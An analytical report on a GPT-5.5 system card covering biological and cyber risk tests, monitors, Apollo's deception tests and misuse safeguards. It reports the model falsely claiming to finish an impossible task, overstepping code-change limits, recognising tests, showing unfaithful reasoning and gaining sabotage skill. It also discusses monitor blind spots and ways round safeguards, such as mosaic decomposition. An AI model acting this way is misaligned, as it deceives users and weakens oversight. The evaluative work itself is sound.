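The biochemistry test covers subjects such as chemical reactions and the effects of mutations on proteins. OpenAI considers these skills correlated with biological risk, although they don't directly help someone cause harm. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, compared with 30.97% for GPT-5.4 and 39.26% for GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further if a new model scored 30 points higher than the last one. This rule can miss steady progress, because three releases that each gained 20 points would raise the score from 31% to 91% without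 triggering an investigation.

In the DNA-design test, the model has to redesign a random sequence of 3,000 base pairs so that a particular transcription factor, a protein that helps turn genes on or off, binds to it strongly. Other software predicts how strongly the factor would bind, and OpenAI compares the result with a design from Ledidi, a freely available program. GPT-5.5 beat Ledidi in 13.82% of 550 problems, compared with 12.82% for GPT-5.4, a difference of five or six problems.

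At designing DNA, GPT-5.5 beat a free program only about one time in seven, far below the 80% win rate that OpenAI set as its threshold for concern. Anyone with harmful intentions would do better to use the program. This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 wasn't itself a strong DNA designer, but it doesn't show how well the model could operate specialised design software for someone else.

GPT-5.5 came closer to the threshold on a test whose result OpenAI published in July. The test uses variants of the shell of AAV, a harmless virus, which gene therapies often use to carry genetic material. The model receives measurements for 5,000 variants and must predict how well another 1,000 will package their contents. The score measures how closely the predicted ranking matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesswork. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, compared with 0.288 for a simple baseline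 and a provisional threshold of 0.600.

### What the protein-binding score can show

Predicting which proteins will bind to a target can save a laboratory a lot of trial and error. OpenAI's test presents the model with five candidate proteins intended for the same site on a target. Experiments have shown that exactly one of them binds, but OpenAI doesn't tell the model how many do. The candidates have very similar sequences, and AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, gives all five high confidence scores. The model also gets the predicted 3D structures, a computer and a browser.

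OpenAI set the threshold for concern at 50% because errors compound over a long project. If a project has five steps and each works half the time, all five work on the first try only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). With up to four attempts per problem (pass@4), GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 3.46% and GPT-5.5 Pro 0.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had "minimal capability" to tell binders from non-binders.

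But lack of knowledge can't explain a score this low. Naming one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time. Four independent guesses would include the right answer with probability

1 − (1 − 0.2)^4 ≈ 59%.

A random guesser would therefore pass OpenAI's 50% line without knowing any biology, unless the grading is stricter than this. OpenAI doesn't describe the answer format or the grading rule. Since the model doesn't know how many candidates bind, one possibility is that it labels all five and gets credit only if every label is correct. There are 2^5 = 32 ways to label five candidates, so a random labeller would succeed at least once in four attempts with probability

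1 − (31/32)^4 ≈ 12%.

GPT-5.5's score is far below that as well. A model can do worse than chance if it keeps making the same kind of mistake. One such mistake is easy to make here because all five candidates look good according to AlphaFold 2, so a model that relies on the program may label several as binders. Under all-or-nothing grading it would then score zero, even if it had correctly judged which candidate was most promising. Refusals or badly formatted answers could also lower the score, but OpenAI doesn't report how often either occurred.

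The fall from GPT-5.4's score is hard to interpret for the same reason. If OpenAI set one problem for each of the 492 binding sites in its dataset, the scores mean that GPT-5.4 solved 17 problems and GPT-5.5 solved 2. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.4 on general biochemistry, so the lower score may reflect a change in how it answers rather than a loss of knowledge about proteins.

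GPT-5.5 almost never gave an answer that OpenAI's grader accepted. This is some evidence that it couldn't run a protein-design project alone, but only weak evidence that it couldn't help an expert. A model that reliably narrowed five candidates to two would help someone with a laboratory, yet it could still score zero. OpenAI could test for this kind of help by asking the model for a single choice or a ranking and reporting how the result compares with chance. In July, OpenAI instead lowered its threshold for concern to 30% after surveying 20 experts, and still didn't explain the grading.

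### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. SecureBio published its own report, which is much more detailed than the summary in OpenAI's card.

The later checkpoint scored 52.0% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest of any model SecureBio had tried. It was the first OpenAI model to beat every expert who had taken that test. It scored 56.2% on molecular biology and 64.7% on work with especially dangerous human pathogens, again ahead of all the experts. The experts often answered only some of the questions, so the comparison is a little rough.

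GPT-5.5 did less well on World Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It scored 53.2%, while GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the questions they answered. OpenAI's earlier models refused to answer about 16% of the test, so their scores may leave out some of the harder questions.

SecureBio also tested whether the model could carry out tasks with software. One set of tests, ABC-Bench, covers designing DNA fragments, getting them past the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, and programming a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on all three tasks and better than the median expert, but it didn't set a new record. A second set, ABLE, divides a protein-design project into nine tasks that use specialised programs such as AlphaFold 3. This is closer to the danger that the DNA-design test doesn't cover.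 GPT-5.5 seemed about as capable as other leading models, but it refused so many ABLE tasks that SecureBio couldn't draw firm conclusions.

GPT-5.5 sometimes refused only partially. It would decline a request, suggest a safer alternative and then answer much of the original question while working on the alternative. In the ABLE planning task, it included a refusal in every run and still earned points. When it refused to help evade DNA screening, it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. A tester who counts refusal statements would therefore overestimate how much dangerous help the model withholds.

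Three of SecureBio's scientists also spent about 22 hours talking with the checkpoints. The models tended to discuss dangerous topics at a conceptual level and hold back practical details. SecureBio thought that this would probably limit how much the models could help novices, but that experienced people could still use them to identify obstacles and plan research. In one conversation, GPT-5.5 proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. In another, it misread a paper and kept defending the error until an expert pointed it out.

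In the original PDF, OpenAI reported that the checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model. In the later web version, OpenAI described their behaviour as consistent with GPT-5.4, which matches SecureBio's report. GPT-5.5 got a lower safety score than GPT-5.4 on SecureBio's test of which requests a model refuses, but the comparison wasn't fair because GPT-5.4 had its filters on. The evidence therefore doesn't support the original claim of stronger refusals.

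SecureBio's scientists found that an innocent-sounding explanation could sometimes weaken a refusal, though they didn't test jailbreaks systematically. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.5's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a "critical biosecurity consideration", but it wasn't claiming that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level.

The checkpoints also differed slightly from the released model, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests. In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 59.7% on World Class Bio, more than six points higher than the checkpoint. The increase may reflect improvements in the released model or a change in the test settings.

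### CAISI's comparison with GPT-5

CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to assess whether GPT-5.5 could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It compared GPT-5.5 with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that helpful-only models have no trained tendency to refuse requests and run without the external filters.

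According to OpenAI, CAISI's testing didn't indicate a "broad increase" in relevant biological capabilities. This supports keeping GPT-5.5 at High, because OpenAI already applied its High-level biological safeguards to GPT-5, and is some evidence against a jump to Critical. But GPT-5.5 could still have improved in particular areas, and OpenAI published no scores or descriptions of the scenarios. CAISI tested a checkpoint with reduced refusals, but OpenAI doesn't say that it never refused, and any remaining refusals could have hidden part of an improvement.

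CAISI's finding is compatible with GPT-5.5's high scores on SecureBio's tests, because the model could answer more virology questions than earlier models without being much more useful to experts, who already know many of the answers.

### AI research ability

OpenAI sets the High threshold for self-improvement at the equivalent of a capable mid-career research engineer, and the original PDF of the system card states that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching it. However, the PDF's section on self-improvement mistakenly states that GPT-5.4 Thinking, rather than GPT-5.5, fell short. The results in that section are for GPT-5.5, and the mistake probably came from reusing the previous card's text. OpenAI corrected the name in the web version, although the card's update note mentions only added information about safeguards for outside developers.

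Two of the four tests measure fairly routine engineering. In Monorepo-Bench, the model must reproduce changes that people made to a large OpenAI codebase, and hidden tests check the result. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than earlier models. In MLE-Bench, the model builds machine-learning systems for 30 past Kaggle competitions, where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The score is the share of competitions in which it would have won at least a bronze medal. According to Mowshowitz, the score rose from 23% to 37%, or from about 7 competitions to 11.

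The debugging test is closer to the work of an AI researcher. It uses 41 real bugs from experiments at OpenAI, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, the highest so far but not significantly better than GPT-5.4's. OpenAI also compared results by task length, counting any help that would have let a stuck researcher continue as a success. Even by this standard, GPT-5.5 was less reliable on longer problems.

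OpenAI-Proof Q&A contains 20 harder problems, each of which delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model can examine the code and records from the time and must explain what went wrong. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex did best, at 5.8%, and Mowshowitz gave GPT-5.5's score as 1.7%. Solving one problem in a single run would score 5%, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs to get 1.7%. One success in 60 attempts would produce this score. With so few successes, the difference between the models may be due to chance.

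The near-zero score was also weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was below the threshold. OpenAI dropped the test in July after finding that some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions. Even the solvable ones had taken a whole team more than a day, so a mid-career engineer working alone might also have failed many of them. OpenAI replaced Monorepo-Bench at the same time because models were scoring too close to the maximum.

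The debugging results support OpenAI's conclusion better, because GPT-5.5 fell well short on problems that individual researchers had solved. GPT-5.6 later did meaningfully better on the same test, so the test had left room for improvement. Mowshowitz thought the High threshold was set far too high but agreed that GPT-5.5 hadn't reached it. A model that solves half of such bugs could still save researchers a lot of time, but OpenAI's tests didn't measure how much faster its staff worked with GPT-5.5.

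## What the card reported about honesty, misaligned behaviour and everyday safety

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.5 follows instructions, tells the truth about its own work and avoids accidental damage when people aren't trying to misuse it. Developers call a model's behaviour misaligned when it goes against what its users or developer want. GPT-5.5's behaviour was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4's when the models worked on OpenAI's own code, though serious cases were rare. In outside tests, GPT-5.5 was more likely than earlier models to claim it had finished an impossible task, and it seldom admitted that it didn't know an answer.

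### Replaying real coding sessions

Many alignment tests put a model in an invented situation, and the model may notice that the situation isn't real. To avoid this problem, OpenAI replayed real work. Its employees use coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands with little supervision. OpenAI's test, which it calls resampling, starts from records of those sessions and has four steps:

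1. OpenAI picks a point in a session where an employee has just made a request, and discards everything that happened afterwards.
2. GPT-5.5 continues from that point. GPT-5.4 does the same, for comparison.
3. When the model tries to use a tool that depends on something outside the codebase, such as a web service, another language model makes up the tool's reply. This keeps an unreleased model away from live systems that it could damage.
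4. A monitor, which is also a language model, reads the result, assigns any misbehaviour to a category and grades its severity from 0 to 4.

The third step is difficult because a session can involve hundreds of tool calls. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI made the simulated tool replies more realistic. The simulator has access to the original session and can run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool replies and read network services without changing them. The researchers then had a judge based on GPT-5.4 compare a real continuation with a simulated one and pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 might still detect clues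 that a GPT-5.4 judge missed.

OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than GPT-5.4 in several categories, and that nearly all of the misbehaviour was of low severity. Both models reached severity level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4. In some of the clearest increases, GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or made changes when the user had only asked a question. Mowshowitz called the result backsliding. The next family of models may have gone further in the same direction. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, noted that OpenAI had reported more attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to deceive or get around restrictions.

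The equal rates at level 3 are less precise than they look. Williams and colleagues describe a sample of about 120,000 sessions. If OpenAI graded that many for each model, a rate that rounds to 0.01% could mean anywhere from 6 to 17 sessions, so one model could have had more than twice as many level-3 cases as the other. Finding no level-4 cases in 120,000 sessions would also be compatible with a true rate of about 30 per million.

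OpenAI's descriptions of the result also differ. In its discussion of internal use, OpenAI said GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in "most" categories, not several. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also says "most". OpenAI also said it had no evidence of high-severity misalignment in either model, which is hard to reconcile with a level-3 rate above zero unless only level 4 counts as high.

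Some evidence suggests that the method works. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions, so the simulation alone probably doesn't explain GPT-5.5's higher rates. Williams and colleagues also used the method to forecast how often models would misbehave in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In 13 cases where the rate of some kind of forbidden content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with 7 times for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

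But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and one was far too low. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

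### How much the monitor could miss

The resampling results depend on the accuracy of the monitor that graded them. OpenAI measured the monitor's recall, the share of known cases it catches, by running it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled level 3. The monitor rated them level 3 or higher in 205 of 210 classifications (97.6%).

The relevant sample is closer to 21 than to 210, because ten readings of the same transcript aren't independent tests. Even a monitor that caught all 21 could have a true recall as low as 84%. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it found the transcripts. If the monitor had originally flagged them, the test would overstate its recall, because serious cases it had missed would never have entered the sample.

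On another 63 transcripts that OpenAI considered borderline level 3, recall was 69%. The monitor rated nearly all of them at least level 2, so it usually flagged a problem but often underrated its severity.

OpenAI also tested whether the monitor would detect kinds of serious misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe. For each known case, OpenAI removed the relevant category from the instructions, or almost all the detail about it, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of the level-3 cases at least level 2, but it rated fewer than half of them level 3.

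OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts at levels 3 and 4, so if new kinds of misbehaviour resemble the old ones, the monitor would grade most serious cases of a new kind too low for a reviewer to normally see them. The finding also weakens OpenAI's statement that resampling turned up no "novel severe misalignment", because the monitor is most likely to underrate novel misbehaviour.

However, reviewers don't need to see every case to discover a new problem. If each of five cases independently had a 45% chance of getting a level-3 rating, the chance that at least one would get it is 1 − 0.55^5, or about 95%. In practice, the monitor would probably miss similar cases together, because the same gap in its instructions would lead it to misjudge them all. A single serious act could also do its damage before anyone had a second chance to notice the problem. OpenAI was developing extra stages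 of monitoring to send unusual cases at levels 1 and 2 to reviewers.

### Reading the model's reasoning

GPT-5.5 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a monitor can read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI tested how informative the reasoning is ("monitorability") and how well the model can alter it on request ("controllability").

In the monitorability tests, GPT-5 Thinking monitors the model by trying to infer something about its behaviour from its reasoning. OpenAI scores the monitor using g-mean², which is normally the product of how often it detects a property that is present and how often it correctly reports that the property is absent. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero, and one that is right 90% of the time on each scores 81%. On average, GPT-5.5 was about as monitorable as other models in the GPT-5 series, and monitors that could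 read its reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions. The average excludes a test called Anti-scheming, which OpenAI had suspended until it could fix a grading mismatch.

GPT-5.5 did worse than earlier models on two tests with health questions. In both, the model receives extra information, and the monitor has to judge whether that information influenced the answer.

- *Evidence supplied with the question.* The monitor raised more false alarms. GPT-5.5 would consider the answer that the evidence supported and then choose another, but the monitor treated the rejected answer as the model's choice. Clearer instructions to the monitor helped only a little. OpenAI blamed the monitor, and monitorability was still 96%.
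- *The patient's own diagnosis.* Here the monitor missed more cases. GPT-5.5 discussed the patient's opinion warily, often wondered whether it was a trap, and didn't cite it as evidence. Across many answers, though, it was more likely to give the diagnosis that the patient had suggested.

The second result is more worrying because a better monitor could fix the false alarms but may not be able to detect an influence that is missing from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI attributed this result to lower faithfulness, meaning that the written reasoning less accurately reflected what had shaped the answer.

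A model that can control its reasoning might be able to hide a plan from a monitor, so a low controllability score is good. OpenAI's tests pair ordinary problems with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid certain words. When the reasoning was 50,000 characters long, very roughly 8,000 words, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 0.2% of cases, compared with 0.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.5% for GPT-5.2. Shorter reasoning is generally easier to control, so these figures probably understate how well the models can control their reasoning on quick tasks. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for leading models.

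OpenAI acknowledged that these tests address the real concern only indirectly. They measure whether a model can follow an instruction about the style of its reasoning, whereas the danger is that a model with its own reasons to deceive might leave something out. Low controllability doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete. In the test with patients' opinions, for example, GPT-5.5's reasoning didn't show an influence on its answers, even though the model could hardly control its reasoning on request.

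### Apollo Research's tests for deception

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems secretly pursue goals their developers don't want, tested a checkpoint representative of the final GPT-5.5. It tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, among other things. A model that sandbagged in cyber or biology tests might get a lower risk rating from OpenAI than it should.

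Apollo tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving the model a reason to do badly and checking whether its score falls. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag on any of these tests. In two of them, it answered every question correctly with or without the incentive. In a third, which rewarded a score below 50%, it got 99.6% right.

However, GPT-5.5 often recognised that the third test was a test. In 52% of the samples that included the incentive, its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that it was in an alignment test, and sometimes it identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. Without the incentive, the figure was 0%, so the incentive apparently revealed the test. A model that recognises such a test might answer honestly because it expects someone to check, but still underperform when it believes a low score would actually benefit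 it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the wider problem that models may hide abilities or appear more cooperative than they are when they recognise a test.

GPT-5.5 still got only 0.4% of the answers wrong. Even if all the errors came from the 48% of samples in which it expressed no suspicion that it was being tested, its accuracy in those samples would be about 99.2%, so it didn't sandbag in them either.

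But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of scheming tests. When they asked GPT-5.2 whether records of those tests came from an evaluation or from real use, it identified 99.99% as evaluations. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hadn't noticed, although GPT-5.2 may have recognised these tests only when asked.

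Across all of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 showed at least moderate awareness of being tested in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.5's rate was the highest until May, when Meta's Muse Spark set a new record, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness far less often than GPT-5.5, but it may still notice tests without saying so.

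Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.007% of replayed ChatGPT conversations and 0.018% of real ones. But everyday conversations seldom give a model a strong reason to deceive. Apollo's tests do, though they often look artificial. Neither method therefore reliably shows how GPT-5.5 would behave if it had a real incentive to deceive and believed that nobody was checking.

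Apollo also looked for covert actions, in which a model misrepresents or hides something that its users or developers would want to know. GPT-5.5 did this on only one of the tasks, a programming task that no model could complete. It lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex. These rates depend partly on how Apollo defines lying, and *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* explains that Apollo had already adopted a stricter definition for this task after GPT-5's release.

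Of Apollo's results, this one matters most in practice, because people use GPT-5.5 for long jobs that they don't watch closely and often rely on its report to decide whether the work is done. The model's awareness of tests is little reason to discount the result, since an awareness that encouraged good behaviour would be expected to make such lies less common. However, the 29% rate applies to one impossible task, and the model probably lies less often about ordinary work.

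GPT-5.5 was also better at sabotage when Apollo asked for it, with an average score of 0.67 compared with 0.61 for the strongest earlier checkpoint. It beat people on every hard task for which Apollo had human results. Apollo nevertheless found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. That comparison doesn't establish that the risk from either generation is low.

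For its own use of the model, OpenAI reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 had the inclination or the long-range autonomy to copy itself out of the company's systems or successfully sabotage research. OpenAI based its argument about autonomy on indirect tests and on internal use, where the model had trouble staying coherent and keeping to a goal. Because the model's sabotage skills had improved, OpenAI's case depends heavily on those limits and on the low rate of serious misbehaviour.

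### Forbidden content, hidden instructions and lost work

OpenAI's routine safety tests gave mixed results. The scores below are shares of successful outcomes, so higher is better.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism, difficult prompts | 1.000 | 0.925 |
| Hate, difficult prompts | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Harassment, difficult prompts | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 0.977 | 0.937 |
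| Resisting prompt injection | 0.998 | 0.963 |
| Avoiding destructive actions | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Undoing only its own changes | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Preserving the user's work | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The difficult prompts resemble real conversations in which earlier models responded badly, so the scores don't reflect ordinary use. OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 on a par with GPT-5.4. It attributed the lower hate score to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. It said the declines in most categories were not statistically significant, but didn't identify the exceptions. On a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses, about one in 1,800, might break its harassment rules before any other filter intervened.

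On self-harm, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 2.3% to 6.3% in long conversations with a simulated user who tries to draw out harmful replies. OpenAI didn't comment on the increase.

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to try to make the model obey the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI tested known attacks that arrive through connectors, the links between ChatGPT and other services. The failure rate rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.4 to 3.7% for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not explain the increase. It matters because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent chance of working, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 4% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 53% of the time against GPT-5.5. Real attempts aren't independent, and other protections may stop some of them.

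GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 at avoiding accidental damage. In difficult clean-up tasks, where the model must undo its own changes without touching anyone else's, it succeeded perfectly about half the time, compared with less than a fifth for GPT-5.4. However, it still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of cases. The improvement also contrasts with the resampling results, in which GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own. OpenAI had trained the model specifically for this kind of clean-up, and that training may not have carried over to other coding work.

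### Factual accuracy

OpenAI reported that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, and that its responses contained a factual error 3% less often. Both figures come from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Taken literally, the first figure means that at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because a 23% increase from a higher share would exceed 100%. OpenAI may have meant instead that the share of false claims fell by 23%.

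The two improvements differ because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. Suppose a GPT-5.4 response makes ten independent claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. The response then has a 40% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95^10). If the chance of error per claim falls by 23% but the number of claims rises to between 12 and 13, the chance of at least one error is still about 39%, so a user who wants an answer without mistakes gains very little.

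An outside benchmark seemed to tell a very different story. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and GPT-5.5 had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) compared this with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The figure doesn't mean that 86% of GPT-5.5's answers were false. Artificial Analysis calculates the rate as

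wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted),

which leaves out everything the model got right. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model at the time. Of the remaining 43%, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time, or on about 37% of all questions. It gave a partial answer or declined to answer on only about 6%. Opus 4.7's published scores imply that it got about 46% right and 20% wrong. GPT-5.5 therefore knew more, but it also gave nearly twice as many wrong answers because it so rarely declined to answer.

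OpenAI's results and the benchmark's are compatible because they measure different things. OpenAI compared the claims GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 made in conversations. The benchmark measures what a model can recall without search tools, and *AA-Omniscience* (2025) explains that it penalises wrong guesses but not abstentions. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 on this benchmark came mostly from better recall, while hallucination improved only modestly. Artificial Analysis has since reported a much lower hallucination rate, 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a later version of the benchmark.

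OpenAI's estimates from ordinary ChatGPT prompts also showed an increase in fabricated facts. The company suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, and said it would investigate.

GPT-5.5 also had trouble rejecting questions that made no sense. BullshitBench consists of 100 plausible-sounding but meaningless questions, such as how a switch from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 pushed back about 45% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.5 Pro did so about 35% of the time. Peter Gostev of Arena.ai, who published the results, suggested that reasoning models often use extra computation to rationalise the nonsense.

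## The safeguards against misuse and how they were tested

OpenAI guards against misuse of GPT-5.5 with trained refusals, automatic monitors, account enforcement and restricted access. It added to its existing safeguards because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors.

### How a risky request passes through the layers

OpenAI's May post *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of a risky request, in which a user points the model to a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, and asks for a working exploit. A security team could use the exploit to confirm that a patch works, while a criminal could use it to break into sites that haven't installed the patch. Much security work is dual-use in this way, and the wording of a request often doesn't show who is asking.

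As the first layer of protection, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive acts, such as deploying malware or stealing passwords. It also tried to reduce unnecessary refusals. If the model refuses the React request, it offers safer help instead, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions or rules for spotting attacks in a server's logs.

The second layer is a monitor that runs outside the model and checks both what the user writes and what the model produces. A fast classifier first decides whether the text concerns cybersecurity at all. If it does, a second language model, the "safety reasoner", works out where the text belongs in a taxonomy of cyber threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. In the February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI described the taxonomy's three most important categories:

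- *Low-risk dual use.* Educational or legitimate security work that could plausibly help an attacker.
- *High-risk dual use.* Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by AI agents, large-scale scanning, or the use of attack tools on well-protected systems, as long as the request stops short of doing damage.
- *Harmful actions.* Working malware, theft of passwords or data, destruction, and chained exploitation of other people's systems.

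If the monitor blocks the React request, the user sees a notice about a possible cybersecurity risk and a link to apply for Trusted Access for Cyber. In less clear cases, the reply may just arrive late. OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that such a check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

In the third layer, OpenAI monitors accounts over time, which is meant to catch people whose requests look acceptable individually but not as a pattern. When an account reaches a set level of cyber risk, OpenAI may review it automatically, and sometimes manually. The company can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for Trusted Access, withdraw advanced cyber help, or ban the user.

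OpenAI published no accuracy figures for GPT-5.5's monitor, but it did publish them for GPT-5.3-Codex's. On a deliberately hard set of examples, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, the safety reasoner caught 77.8% of forbidden user prompts and 88.8% of forbidden responses. Only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses it flagged were actually forbidden.

Precision can be low on ordinary traffic too, because forbidden content is rare there. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cyber responses are forbidden, and the monitor catches 89 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise 495 false alarms, and only 15% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI accepted low precision to catch more misuse, but acknowledged that the extra alarms could delay the detection of "truly malicious actors".

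### What OpenAI added for GPT-5.5

With GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended the monitor to restrict large-scale vulnerability research, in which AI agents search software for flaws with little supervision, and chained exploit development, in which the model combines several weaknesses into one attack. These restrictions apply to anyone outside Trusted Access. In February, any logged-in user could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber capabilities by default, subject to monitoring, and only people who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity.

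OpenAI chose these limits after its capability tests, and they fit the results. GPT-5.5's main weakness in VulnLMP was choosing which leads to pursue. An attacker might overcome this weakness by trying them all, so it makes sense to restrict searching at scale even for a model that can't complete the hardest attacks.

The limits work only if OpenAI can recognise a large project. An attacker could divide the project into small tasks that each look harmless, or spread it over several accounts. In February OpenAI called the first tactic "mosaic decomposition" and described it as under-studied. It also acknowledged that banned users might return under new identities. The GPT-5.5 system card doesn't report how often the new limits catch projects that someone has split up.

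### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for verified security professionals, in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence at the time. In April, nine days before the GPT-5.5 launch, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued that it shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that access should depend on clear criteria and identity checks, applied as automatically as possible.

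Individuals verify their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes, according to Willison's (2026) blog post on the announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. The check gives OpenAI a named person to hold responsible and makes a ban harder to evade, but it doesn't reveal what that person intends to do.

By May there were three levels of access, and the React example shows how they differ. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write the exploit. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote it, along with a vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version in limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, accepted that request as well, building a tool for attacking the live site and demonstrating the attack on a test server.

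The user in that last example supplied a domain name but no evidence of permission to attack it. Trusted Access still forbids exploiting third-party systems, but a model can't determine who owns a site from its domain name. At the most permissive level, OpenAI therefore relies largely on vetting the user and monitoring afterwards. The company wrote that broader access would require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

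From 1 June, OpenAI also required individuals with access to the most permissive models to use phishing-resistant account security, because anyone who took over such an account would get its privileges. A later OpenAI help page limits Trusted Access to a customer's internal work, so a security firm can't pass it on to its own clients. OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak Access, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported in August that the programme had two new tiers, Blue and Red.

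Tighter filters also affect people who protect systems. OpenAI consulted advisers from its Cyber Frontier Risk Council on where the safeguards might hinder legitimate defence. They advised keeping much authorised vulnerability research open to ordinary users, provided that the work concerns the user's own systems, open-source software or a laboratory set-up, and that the model produces only defensive material, such as a reproduction of a crash or a test of a patch. They thought some advanced defensive work might be too sensitive to open to everyone, but that verified defenders and emergency response teams still needed access to it.

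The React request shows why this line is hard to draw. Someone could make it to test a patch, a use the advisers wanted to protect, but the answer would be a working exploit. A filter that checks only the text must either refuse some defenders or help some attackers. Trusted Access is a reasonable way to add information about who is asking, but it doesn't help volunteer open-source maintainers who haven't applied or don't want to hand over an ID. OpenAI said it was using the advisers' comments to refine the boundary.

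### The API update of 24 April

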